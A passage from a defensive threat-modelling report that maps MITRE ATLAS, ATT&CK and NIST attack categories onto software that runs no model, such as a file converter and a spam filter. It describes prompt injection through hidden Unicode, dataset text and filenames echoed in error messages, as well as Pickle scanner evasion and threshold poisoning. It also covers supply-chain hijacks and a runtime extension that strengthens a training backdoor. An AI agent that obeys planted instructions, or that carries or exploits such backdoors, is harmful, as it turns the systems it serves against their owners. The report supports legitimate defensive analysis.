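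The label can also mislead about ordinary attacks. "Command and Scripting Interpreter" (AML.T0050), running commands through a system's own scripting tools, is labelled only Demonstrated, although intruders on ordinary networks do it routinely. MITRE defines the labels for AI-enabled systems, so a low label may just mean that nobody has yet recorded a case involving AI. For a file converter or a notebook server, the record of the matching ATT&CK technique is probably better evidence.

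### What ATT&CK has taken in about AI

Version 19 of ATT&CK, from April 2026, covered AI mainly as a tool for attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes a new technique, "Query Public AI Services", in which an attacker asks a chatbot or similar service for information about a target. Another new technique, "Generate Content", covers producing false documents, voices or video. The victim of either technique might not use any AI.

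Generating content doesn't have to involve AI either, since the entry also covers material that people write by hand or buy. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains this as a focus on behaviour over tools, because AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. On that view, most AI-assisted crime fits into ATT&CK without much change. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK this way to map a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers' use of AI.

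One addition in version 19 did touch on AI as a target. It covers text hidden with invisible Unicode characters. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of a prompt injection in which an email looks harmless to a person but contains hidden instructions for the AI system that processes it.

Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added both "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the Enterprise matrix, according to MITRE. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions, including prompt injection. This matches MITRE's totals, which show five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than in April. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), also mentions information theft through AI agents.

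Prompt injection is now in both catalogues, and ATLAS has had an entry for it since October 2023. The older division put attacks on AI in ATLAS and everything else in ATT&CK. It was never quite clean, because ATLAS also contains attacks such as deepfake phishing, in which AI is only the attacker's tool, but now ATT&CK also includes an attack on AI.

Adding prompt injection to ATT&CK seems sensible on the whole. An assistant that can read a company's mail is part of the company's network, and the people who defend that network are more likely to consult ATT&CK than ATLAS. The developers of a tool server may benefit too, because they would naturally review it as a web service and use ATT&CK to do so. How much it helps them depends on whether the entry covers the service that stored the planted text as well as the agent that read it.

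Dividing attacks between ATLAS and ATT&CK means that MITRE has to keep two descriptions of one attack consistent, and it has already had trouble keeping the two catalogues aligned. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) promised in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that ATLAS would update whenever ATT&CK released a new version. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into "stealth", which covers hiding from security tools, and "defense impairment", which covers disabling them (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). SCYTHE, a security company, advised reassigning existing detection rules to the new tactics. The ATLAS data of July 2026 still had a single defense evasion tactic.

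### One attack in both catalogues

The ShadowRay attack shows how the division works in practice. Ray is infrastructure that spreads computing jobs, often AI training, over a group of machines, and it can accept a job without running a model. Colter and colleagues describe how unknown attackers spent seven months sending their own jobs to other people's Ray systems, which was possible because the interface for submitting jobs didn't check who was authorised to use it. The attackers stole sensitive information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

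The table gives one way to classify the attack. Colter and colleagues don't describe the search for exposed systems or say that the stolen information included models, but both are plausible in an attack of this kind.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Search for exposed Ray systems | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Active Scanning (T1595) |
| Submit a job without authorisation | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
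| Run commands on the machines | Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) |
| Gather passwords and other files | Data from Local System (AML.T0037) | Data from Local System (T1005) |
| Gather models and datasets | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | No linked entry |
| Send the information out | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Several techniques under Exfiltration (TA0010) |
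| Mine cryptocurrency | Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Resource Hijacking (T1496) |

Either catalogue can describe the first four steps, and the technique names are the same in both. ATLAS is less useful for the last steps. It has only the brief pointer for sending data out, and "Financial Harm" describes the victim's loss but not how the attacker caused it. "Cost Harvesting" (AML.T0034) doesn't cover the mining either, because MITRE defines it as running up a victim's costs to hurt the victim and expressly distinguishes it from using the machines for the attacker's own purposes. ATT&CK's "Resource Hijacking" fits the mining exactly.

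ATT&CK would have covered less of the attack if the attackers had focused more on the models. Suppose they had used the same access to alter a model during training, so that it approved any loan application containing a certain phrase. ATT&CK could record that somebody manipulated stored data, but ATLAS would be needed to record that the result was a poisoned model (AML.T0018.000), which would keep approving those applications after the owners had removed the intruders and closed the security hole.

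ATLAS and ATT&CK list what attackers do, so a team can learn from them that strangers may exploit a service exposed to the internet, but it has to find out for itself whether its own service checks who is sending the jobs. Ray's users could not have learned about Ray's missing check from either catalogue. Colter and colleagues explain that security scans also left it out because of a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or a feature.

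## Which attacks still apply to software that runs no model?

Neither the NIST taxonomy nor ATLAS explains how to decide whether an attack applies to software that runs no model, but their definitions suggest a test. An attack technique needs an asset worth attacking, a way for the attacker to access it, and a stage of the life cycle when that access exists. If a component has all three, the technique applies directly. If the component's output gives the attacker that access to another system, the technique applies indirectly. Otherwise, the team can mark the entry "not applicable".

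Evasion applies to a spam filter whose only connection to machine learning is one number, but not to the format converter, even though the converter imports a whole machine learning library.

### Where the three conditions come from

The test is an interpretation of the published definitions, and neither NIST nor MITRE has endorsed it. In the NIST taxonomy, the attacker's goal indicates the asset, and the attacker's capability is the form of access. Vassilev and colleagues also place each attack at training or deployment. ATLAS entries often give the same information in prose. For extraction, MITRE describes the asset as a private model and the access as repeated queries through its inference API, which lets outside programs send input to the running model.

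*Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists the access that published experiments assumed the attacker had. Extraction required "massive queries to the model". Energy-latency attacks required at least the ability to send the model input, and data poisoning required the ability to add training data. Code injection, where the attacker hides commands in a model file, required only the ability to distribute a malicious model. Of these four attacks, only code injection can succeed without anybody training or running a model, and according to the guide it has no counterpart in the NIST taxonomy.

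A technique fails the test if any one condition is missing. The converter holds its customers' valuable models, but nobody can query them there, so extraction by query fails for lack of access. Someone who buys a finished spam filter can send it any message, but they can't poison its training because that stage ended a year ago.

OWASP, best known for its guidance on web application security, used a simpler test in an earlier version of its guide to AI security, which advised readers to drop any threat whose impact could not occur. For example, an attack that identifies individuals in the training data doesn't matter if the data contains no individuals. This test is roughly the asset condition by itself. It would keep extraction on the converter's list, because losing a customer's model would do real harm. Keeping it there is useful if it gets the team thinking about theft, but the team might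 also spend time on defences such as query limits for a program that accepts no queries.

It seems best to reserve "indirectly" for components that give an attacker new access to a training set or a model, because almost any program's output could end up in front of a model. An attacker could write poisoned training examples in a text editor, but the editor gives them no new access. The converter can, because customers trust the files it produces, and an attacker who can tamper with those files may reach a training set or a model that was otherwise out of reach.

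### The converter, attack by attack

Suppose the converter writes datasets as well as translating model files, for example by packing labelled photographs into the layout a training program expects. The library it imports is a machine learning framework, a large collection of code for building and training models.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does it apply to the converter? |
|---|---|---|
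| Evasion | A way to send input to a running model | No |
| Extraction by query | Many queries to a running model | No |
| Membership inference | Answers from a model, or statistics about its data | Not by query, but directly if the converter publishes statistics |
| Energy-latency attack | A way to send input to a running model | No |
| Data poisoning | A way to change training data | Indirectly |
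| Model poisoning | A way to change a model | Indirectly |
| Prompt injection | A way to put text in front of a language model | Indirectly, if the output contains such text |
| Unsafe file loading | A file that the program will open | Directly |
| Dependency compromise | Control of code that the program imports | Directly |

Evasion is the easiest attack to rule out, because it causes wrong predictions and the converter makes none. The models it converts may be vulnerable to evasion once a customer deploys them, but the attacker would then send misleading input to the customer's product, with no help from the converter.

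The team should cross model extraction off the converter's list of threats but keep the model files on its list of assets to protect. Nobody can copy a model by querying the converter, but an intruder could still copy the files. A stolen file would also make it easier to evade the model wherever it runs, since MITRE notes that misleading inputs work best when the attacker has full access to the target model while preparing them.

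Membership inference is less clear-cut, because it didn't begin with models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Homer and others introduced it for statistics computed from genomic data, under the name "tracing attacks". Similarly, the inventors of data reconstruction recovered individual records from published totals, and a large study of that risk led the US Census Bureau to add noise to its 2020 results.

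This matters if the converter publishes summaries of the datasets it writes. For example, it might store the average brightness of all the photographs, which a training program can use to adjust them. An average over 10,000 photographs says very little about any one of them. A table of average blood pressures for small groups of patients could say much more. The ATLAS entry assumes an inference API, so a team that followed its wording would probably miss this. (Somebody who gets hold of the dataset itself can simply look for the record.)

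Energy-latency attacks don't apply to the converter, but an attacker may still be able to overload it with a huge or hard-to-process file, which is an ordinary denial-of-service attack. The Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) project maintains an open format for models and a library for reading, checking and updating files in that format. ONNX (2026) warns that some of the library's tools can run out of resources and advises users to guard against this. A team that removes the energy-latency entry from its list should therefore check that another entry covers ordinary overload.

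Data poisoning applies indirectly. If an attacker can make the converter swap "pedestrian" and "lamp post" in one file out of fifty, the customer will train a model on the wrong labels. The converter's own behavior doesn't change, because it learns nothing from the photographs. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* similarly lists data poisoning among the threats relevant to reporting tools and other "big data" systems that contain no AI model.

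Model poisoning applies in the same way, because an attacker who controls the conversion controls the parameters that the customer receives. The attacker could also change the model's structure. MITRE mentions adding pointless operations that make a model more expensive to run, so an attacker could raise a customer's costs through the converter even though the converter itself runs no model.

Whether prompt injection applies to the converter depends on how the customer uses its output. If the dataset is a collection of support articles that a chatbot will search, an instruction planted in one article may reach the chatbot through the converter. If the dataset contains only photographs and numbers, the customer's model probably never reads any text from it. Error messages can also carry instructions, which is easy to overlook. If an AI agent operates the converter and reads its messages, an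 outsider could put an instruction in the name of a file that the converter can't open, so that the agent reads it in the error message.

Unsafe file loading applies directly, because the converter's job is to open files from strangers. The assets at risk are the machine and everything on it. Pickle is the obvious danger, but a format that stores no commands can also be unsafe. An ONNX model may keep some of its data in separate files and refer to them by path. ONNX's *External Data Security* describes how an attacker could disguise such a reference so that the library reads or overwrites another file on the computer, such as the file where Linux stores hashed passwords.

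The technique in the ATLAS entry "Unsafe AI Artifacts" can apply both directly and indirectly. According to MITRE, the harmful part of a file may take effect when somebody loads it, starts the software that runs the model, or sends the model a request. Only loading happens inside the converter, while the other two happen on the customer's machine after the converter has passed the file on.

Dependency compromise also applies directly, because a hijacked library runs with the converter's permissions as soon as the converter imports it. Importing a machine learning framework matters to the assessment because it brings in a lot of third-party code and several ways of loading files, not for the reason the company's rule assumes.

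### A spam filter that ships one number

The opposite case is a product of build-time machine learning. Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score by adding up points for suspicious phrases. People wrote the phrase list by hand, but the developers used examples to choose the score at which the filter blocks a message. They took the average score of some known spam and the average score of some normal messages, and set the threshold $T$ halfway between them:

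$$T = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{spam}} + \bar{s}_{\text{normal}}}{2}$$

The spam examples score 8, 9 and 10, with an average of 9. The normal ones score 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The threshold is therefore 5.5. The developers write `5.5` into the code and ship it.

Suppose an attacker adds three more messages to the examples, each scoring 10 and labelled "normal". The average of the normal messages rises to $(1 + 2 + 3 + 10 + 10 + 10)/6 = 6$, and the threshold rises to $(9 + 6)/2 = 7.5$. The developers still ship only a constant, but it is now too high, so a message that scores 7, which the filter would have blocked, gets through.

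This is data poisoning in the full sense. The asset is the filter's decisions, the access is a way to add labelled examples, and the stage is data collection before release. MITRE notes that the effect of poisoned data can last after the data is no longer accessible. Here it lasts until somebody recalculates the threshold, and nobody who examines the finished product will find the number 7.5 odd.

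Testing the filter on the six honest messages would not catch this attack. With the threshold at 7.5, the filter still blocks all three spam messages and passes all three normal ones. One defence that Vassilev and colleagues describe removes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. If the developers measured accuracy on the same six messages, that defence would keep all three planted ones. A search for outliers would do better, because planted messages that are labelled normal but score 10 look nothing like the original normal ones.

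The toy numbers do make the attack look easier than it would often be. If a share $f$ of the "normal" examples are planted and score 10, and the rest average 2, the threshold is

$$T = \frac{9 + 2(1 - f) + 10f}{2} = 5.5 + 4f$$

To get a message scoring 7 through, the attacker needs $5.5 + 4f > 7$, which means $f > 0.375$. Two planted examples are enough if there are three honest ones, but the attacker needs 601 if there are 1,000. This fits the warning from Vassilev and colleagues that damaging a model generally by adding wrongly labelled examples may take a large share of the data.

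But the calculation assumes that no score can exceed 10. If scores have no upper limit, a single planted message scoring 100 lets every original spam message through in the small example, because it raises the normal average to 26.5 and the threshold to 17.75. The accuracy check would catch this attack. Capping scores would help, and so would replacing the average with the median (the middle value), at least while planted messages are a minority.

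The 2006 attack on worm signatures worked in a similar way. The researchers generated suspicious network traffic containing fake patterns, and the signature generator built its rules around them. An attacker gets another chance each time developers rebuild such rules. In the real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, including attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn after release. A filter is much harder to poison if its developers calculated the threshold once from their own mail than if they recalculate it every month from messages that users report.

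### Evasion survives and extraction shrinks

Evasion also applies to the filter, with or without poisoning, because spammers write the messages it reads and benefit from influencing its decisions. With the threshold at 5.5, a spammer whose message scores 6 can remove a phrase worth one point and get through. As with an exported decision tree, the attack applies regardless of the form in which the learned rule ships. Vassilev and colleagues note that by 2004 researchers had shown how to evade linear spam classifiers, which add up weighted features much as this filter adds up points.

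Attackers may need nothing more sophisticated than removing a phrase. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

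Evading a single threshold works the same way whether a programmer chose the number by hand or it was learned from data, and the defence is probably the same too. The objection that evading the filter is just rule-dodging, and has nothing to do with machine learning, therefore has some force. But the difference grows with the complexity of what was learned. A programmer who writes a rule can usually explain why it is there and notice when it misfires, while there may be nobody who can do that for 500 learned cut-offs in an exported decision tree. The team should review evasion in either case, and it matters little whether the result is filed under machine learning or business logic.

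OWASP avoids the problem by defining AI broadly enough to include rule-based systems and even "a lookup table based on statistics". Under that definition, the filter is an AI system whether people or an algorithm chose the threshold.

Extraction, on the other hand, becomes almost trivial. Anyone who has the product can open the file and read the threshold, `5.5`. If the filter runs only on the company's server, the attacker can find the threshold by trial and error. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 in small steps and the attacker can adjust a test message to any score. They try a message scoring 5, then one scoring 7.5 or 2.5 depending on the result, and so on. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so ten attempts locate the threshold to within about 0.01.

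The number usually isn't worth stealing for its own sake, but knowing it helps with evasion. Vassilev and colleagues say that extraction is often a step towards other attacks. The attacker needs to extract the number only once, since every customer has the same constant. MITRE makes the same point about devices that run copies of one model, where an attacker can test an attack on one copy and then use it against many.

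Even a single number can reveal something about the training data. Suppose an attacker reads the threshold of 5.5 and already knows five of the six scores: 8, 9 and 10 for spam, and 1 and 2 for normal mail. The spam scores average 9, so the normal average must be $2 \times 5.5 - 9 = 2$. The three normal scores therefore add up to 6, and the missing one is 3. This is a small data reconstruction attack. It requires the attacker to know almost all the data already, which researchers have also assumed when reconstructing data from neural networks. With thousands of examples and a rounded threshold, the rounding error would hide the missing score. Dismissing the risk is reasonable for this filter, but less so for a product that ships a detailed table calculated from a few hundred medical records.

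The remaining attacks do not apply to the filter. It compares two numbers, which takes the same time for every message, so energy-latency attacks cannot slow it down. Prompt injection fails because no language model reads the message. The entries relevant to the filter are therefore mostly poisoning and evasion, whereas the converter's most urgent threats are malicious files and hijacked libraries.

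### When "no model" isn't quite true

All the verdicts for the converter depend on the claim that it never makes a prediction. That claim can be wrong in a few ways.

Software that runs no model in one configuration may run one in another. The ONNX library can read and update a model without running it, but it also includes a reference implementation that runs models. A team might use this after each conversion to run the old and new versions on the same sample inputs and compare their outputs. With that option on, a stranger's model runs on the team's machine, and the stranger could have filled it with useless operations to tie the machine up. Evasion still doesn't apply, because the team chooses the sample inputs and nobody relies on the outputs for anything else. Because the option changes the verdict for some attacks, the team has to check the conditions again.

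The option would also make the team depend on a less thoroughly tested part of the library. The ONNX project does not yet consider the reference implementation safe for production use on untrusted inputs. The project fuzzes the model loader and the version converter, feeding them large numbers of malformed inputs to look for crashes, but it does not yet fuzz the part that runs models.

A later version may add a model, as when a labelling tool starts to suggest labels. The developers might see this as a small convenience and leave the old security review unchanged, with evasion still marked "not applicable". The best protection is to record the reason for each verdict along with the version, as in "Not applicable, because version 3.1 makes no predictions", so that the next reviewer knows what to check.

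Facts about a program's network connections can go out of date in the same way. According to ONNX, its core library needs no network access, but versions up to 1.20.1 included a function for loading models from online repositories. OSV's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in that function, rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity. The function would normally warn users and ask for confirmation before loading a model from an unofficial source, but an option called "silent" turned off both steps. The claim about network access and the flaw may relate to different versions, but somebody who relied on the newer document to review an older version would have missed a direct route for a malicious file.

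The hardest case to spot is a model that runs somewhere else. Suppose the converter's developers add a feature that sends a sample of each dataset to a hosted language model, which writes a short description. The converter still contains no model, and the feature needs no machine learning library, so searching the code for such libraries won't reveal it. But anyone who supplies a dataset can now send text to the language model, so prompt injection applies directly to the converter. A search for outgoing connections and access keys would be more likely to find the feature.

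ATLAS has an entry for products that use AI "under the hood", and MITRE warns that their logs or metadata may reveal details of the model. According to OWASP, the supplier operates the model in such an arrangement, but the customer remains responsible for the prompts, the data that the product retrieves, the permissions it gives to tools, and what it does with the answers. A team can therefore leave poisoning of the hosted model largely to the supplier, but it still has to deal with prompt injection through its own datasets. OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label, which seems right for a converter with one AI feature and twenty ordinary ones.

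### How a real project rules threats out

Few published threat models seem to go through the NIST or ATLAS entries for a tool like the converter and explain each exclusion. The closest comparison is ONNX, whose library does much the same work. Its developers have published the threats they consider and the ones they exclude.

ONNX marks four entries "Not applicable": cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery, and the unrestricted upload of dangerous files. All four come from CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses rather than attacks on AI. ONNX explains that none of them apply because its core library is not a web application or a database. In the test's terms, the form of access is missing, since there is no web page to inject a script into and no database to query.

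That is a good reason for the library, but it wouldn't apply to every product built on the library. A company that puts the converter on a website where customers upload their models is running a web application, so it would have to reconsider all four entries, starting with the one on dangerous uploads.

ONNX handles command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to pass their text to the operating system as a command, differently. The library never runs such commands, so the project could have written "not applicable" here too. Instead, it lists their absence as a protection, which the developers enforce through code review and automatic analysis. The converter's team would do better to treat its claim that the converter makes no predictions the same way, because a programmer could make that claim false with one line of code. The team could add an automatic check that fails whenever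 somebody adds a call to the framework's prediction functions.

Other exclusions in the ONNX documents are based on who is responsible, so an excluded attack may still be possible. A February draft by ONNX (2026) left out the separate programs that run ONNX models because other projects maintain them. The August version puts resource exhaustion out of scope and leaves users to deal with it, although ONNX acknowledges that it can happen.

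The ONNX threat model also has no entries for evasion, membership inference or poisoned parameters. According to the February draft, its developers used no standard template. They worked from the library's attack surface (the places where an attacker could reach it) and from known risks of programs that read files. They identified malicious files and compromised dependencies, which are also the two threats that apply directly to the converter under the test. It is somewhat reassuring that two quite different methods led to the same two threats.

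The two approaches give different results for indirect threats. Under the test, model poisoning applies indirectly to any tool that rewrites other people's models. A method that starts from the tool's own attack surface can easily miss this, because a poisoned model needn't crash the tool or corrupt its memory. It is reasonable for ONNX to leave model poisoning out, since a file library can hardly be expected to judge whether a model has a backdoor. But a company that sells converted models to hospitals would probably want to list it, if only to record that somebody else has to check for backdoors.

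## How do attacks reach such software through its suppliers?

The most urgent threats to the converter are malicious files and hijacked libraries, both of which come from outside the team that writes it. An attacker who corrupts something the team downloads can run code on the team's machines or put altered parameters into the converter's output without querying a model.

The table lists five routes. One attack often falls under two ATLAS entries, because MITRE files the delivery under AI Supply Chain Compromise and the step where the victim triggers the attack under User Execution. The matches with ATT&CK are approximate.

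| Route | What the attacker must control | What the victim does | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | A file that the victim trusts | Loads it | Model (AML.T0010.003), Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | User Execution (T1204) |
| Package | A real package's publishing account, or a confusable name | Installs or imports it | AI Software (AML.T0010.001), Malicious Package (AML.T0011.001) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |
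| Build pipeline | A tool that the pipeline runs, or its publishing credentials | Runs its usual build, after which customers install the result | AI Software (AML.T0010.001), if the product is for AI | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |
| Registry | Permission to write to it | Fetches the altered image or model | Container Registry (AML.T0010.004) | Implant Internal Image (T1525) |
| Runtime extension | A package that plugs into the software that trains or runs models | Installs it, then trains or runs a model | AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |

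### Model files that run code

A Pickle file is a small program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that loading one starts a simple virtual machine inside Python, which carries out the file's instructions in order. Some instructions create numbers and lists, while others import a Python function by name and call it. A legitimate model file uses these calls to rebuild its arrays of parameters, but a malicious one can call a function that passes commands to the operating system.

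Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but the Pickle format is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Of the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9% contained Pickle models, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as Pickle. Researchers have found malicious Pickle models on the site that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control of the machine.

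The cleanest defence is a format that holds only data. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores the parameters and little else, so loading it gives an attacker no functions to call. But people who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old Pickle file beside it so that older programs can still load the model. A tool that converts Pickle to SafeTensors must also open the Pickle file first, which exposes the tool itself to any malicious code in the file.

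Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for suspicious function calls. *DITTO* (2026) examined popular, recently created repositories and found 8,859 Pickle-based files with a valid scan result. The scanner had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Warnings are hard to act on when they cover a third of the files. Kellas and colleagues checked by hand one flagged language model with over a million downloads, and found that the model's library legitimately needed every suspicious call.

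Scanners miss some malicious models too, because they work from a list of forbidden functions. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One used functions that weren't on the lists, and the other reached a forbidden function indirectly.

A stricter approach is to let a file call only the functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, now does this by default, but the restriction also blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular Pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had at least one model the restricted loader would reject. Some library developers switch the restriction off in response, so their users have to rely on scanners again.

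PickleBall reads the source code of the library that made a model and works out which functions a genuine file would need. In its developers' test with 252 benign and 84 malicious models, it blocked all the malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones. Users who can't open about one in five benign files may well go back to the unsafe loader. An attacker could still try to cause harm by combining functions that PickleBall allows.

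The practical choice for the converter is probably to accept data-only formats by default and to open Pickle files only when it must, on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

### Hijacked and lookalike packages

Most Python developers get their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository where anybody can publish. An attacker can publish under a name that people will confuse with a real package's. MITRE also warns of attackers who register the names of nonexistent packages that language models have recommended, then wait for someone to install them.

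Users can install a malicious package even when they type the right name. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to PyPI. PyTorch's test builds depended on a package with the same name from PyTorch's own site, but the installer used PyPI's copy when it found both. According to MITRE, the malicious package collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords), login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory.

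The other method is to take over a package that people already use, as happened to LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM lets programs call language models from many companies through one interface. Its gateway forwards requests to the models, which typically run elsewhere, and returns their answers, so it holds its owner's access keys for all those services.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both searched for login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what they found and sent it to a domain made to look like LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the harmful code ran when a program imported the gateway. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an extra file in 1.82.8 that Python runs automatically every time it starts, so a file converter on the same machine could have triggered the theft without using LiteLLM.

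Accounts of the attack's extent differ. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure looks right. The package normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, and 119,000 in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, which is implausible when only people without a fixed version would have received the malicious ones. Over two and a half hours the rate is about 780 a minute. From this PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations simply took the newest version on offer. (The number of victims is unknown, since an automated system may download the same package many times a day.)

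Three days later, the same thing happened to Telnyx, a library for a telecommunications service. Enough trusted reporters flagged it to trigger PyPI's automatic quarantine, but this still took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

Pinning would have protected most users. A developer who pins a dependency names the exact version to install, so a new malicious release has no effect until someone changes the pin. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, and customers who ran it were not affected. PyPI recommends also recording a hash of each package, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so that the installer refuses a file that doesn't match. PyPI notes that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, doesn't give this protection because it records only names and versions.

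Pinning a version keeps out later changes, but it doesn't help if that version was already malicious when the developer chose it. For that, PyPI suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than a certain age, such as three days. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and Telnyx. However, a cooldown also delays security fixes, which leaves a team vulnerable in the meantime. It also relies on somebody else noticing the malware before the cooldown ends. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM, the first after 79 minutes, but that malware was easy to notice. Malware with less obvious effects could easily go undetected for more than three days.

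### A compromised security scanner

LiteLLM's attackers got in through its build pipeline, the automated series of steps that tests, packages and publishes each release. One step ran Trivy, a program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March, from which the attackers spread to several other developer tools. They had used an access token to take over Trivy. Akamai (2026) reports that they had stolen the token three weeks earlier through a badly configured automatic workflow.

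LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why a bad scanner could do so much damage:

- The pipeline didn't pin Trivy, so it fetched the compromised version.
- All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could see information meant for other steps.
- That environment held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere.

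This was their best understanding in the week of the attack, while the investigation was still going on. If it is right, every team that runs a third-party tool where it keeps its publishing passwords has the same weakness, whether or not its product involves AI. The converter's team could pin every library in its product and still lose control of its releases through a tool that customers never see.

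The attackers uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI and did not change the public source code, so a reviewer would have had to compare the published package with the source to find the attack. LiteLLM confirms that people who installed from the source repository were safe. It has since compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source and found that they match.

It has also separated the pipeline's steps and begun to replace its stored passwords with "Trusted Publishers", which lets the build service prove its identity to PyPI and receive a short-lived credential. A thief who copies that credential has little time to use it. Trusted Publishers can also produce a provenance record, a signed statement of where a release came from. A user who checked for this record would notice a release that had bypassed the usual workflow, as the two malicious releases did.

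Trivy's case illustrates a limit of provenance. An attacker may be able to run commands inside a badly configured workflow, and the resulting release would still carry a genuine provenance record. PyPI therefore advises projects to require a person's approval before publishing and to avoid workflows that outsiders can trigger.

The campaign is hard to classify because the same attackers struck LiteLLM, Trivy and Telnyx within nine days, and the three belong in different categories. LiteLLM belongs under the "AI software" branch of ATLAS, where MITRE includes frameworks for connecting programs to generative models. Trivy and Telnyx have no particular connection with AI, so they fit more naturally under T1195. Trend Micro, a security company, concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure; an AI gateway was simply a good place to find credentials.

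### Registries that anyone can write to

Attackers can also tamper with software after the build, in the registry where a team stores finished container images or models. Anyone who can write to the registry can replace an image with a copy that contains an altered model, without breaking into the build. The altered image needn't contain malicious code in the usual sense.

ATLAS case study AML.CS0028 describes this attack and is based on research in *Silent Sabotage*. Oliveira and Fiser, working for Trend Micro, scanned the public internet and found 8,817 supposedly private container registries that anyone could read without a password. About 70% of them (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads. In the 3,579 registries they examined in detail, they found 1,453 different AI models, almost half of them in ONNX format. Some of the models came from companies that sell camera surveillance to cities,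 including models for traffic violations and face recognition.

Oliveira and Fiser judged whether a registry was writable from its replies to test requests, without uploading anything. Their estimate is still credible because an independent researcher they cite did upload harmless images, and succeeded at 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%). We can't tell from the study how many of the 1,453 models were in writable registries, which is the number a defender would most like to know.

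The study also contains no real attack on a model. Oliveira and Fiser did the tampering in a mock-up, and they found no sign that anyone had already tampered with the surveillance companies' models. Trend Micro nevertheless called it "a real-world data poisoning attack" when it announced the case study. Although the study involved real registries, the attack was simulated, which is consistent with MITRE's label for the technique, Demonstrated.

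The first defence is to require a password and keep private registries off the public internet. Customers also need a way to tell whether a model has changed since its owner stored it. Oliveira and Fiser note that the ONNX format has no built-in signature or integrity check and stores its parameters in plain form, so anyone with the right tools can edit them. A data-only format stops a file from running commands, but it does not stop an attacker from changing the parameters.

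Hashes and signatures help if the attacker can't replace them along with the model. A list of hashes in the same writable registry as the model would be worthless. LiteLLM, which now signs its container images, recommends that users fetch the verification key from a specific commit in its source code repository, because an attacker can't change what a commit hash refers to. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved the file. If somebody altered the model before the owner signed it, the altered version will have a valid signature.

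ATLAS fits registry attacks better than ATT&CK does, because MITRE notes in the ATLAS registry entry that an image may contain a manipulated model. The nearest ATT&CK technique covers images that contain malicious code, so it fits an attack that installs password-stealing software but only loosely fits one that changes a few thousand of a model's weights.

### Extensions to a machine learning runtime

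A runtime is the software that carries out a model's calculations. Different makes of chip need different instructions, so runtimes accept extensions from outside developers, and these extensions can often read and change the numbers passing through. A malicious extension may be harmless on a machine that never trains or runs a model. The next two attacks need a model downstream, and both are laboratory demonstrations. They still matter to a team that supplies the surrounding software, because the malicious part is ordinary code in a package and contains no model.

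Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime that strengthens a backdoor during training. Backdoor poisoning normally requires the attacker to plant many examples. Here an accomplice plants as little as one image with the visible trigger on it, and adds a faint pattern of noise that looks like nothing to a person. The extension knows the pattern. If $c$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ its strength, the extension compares each training image $x$ with it by calculating

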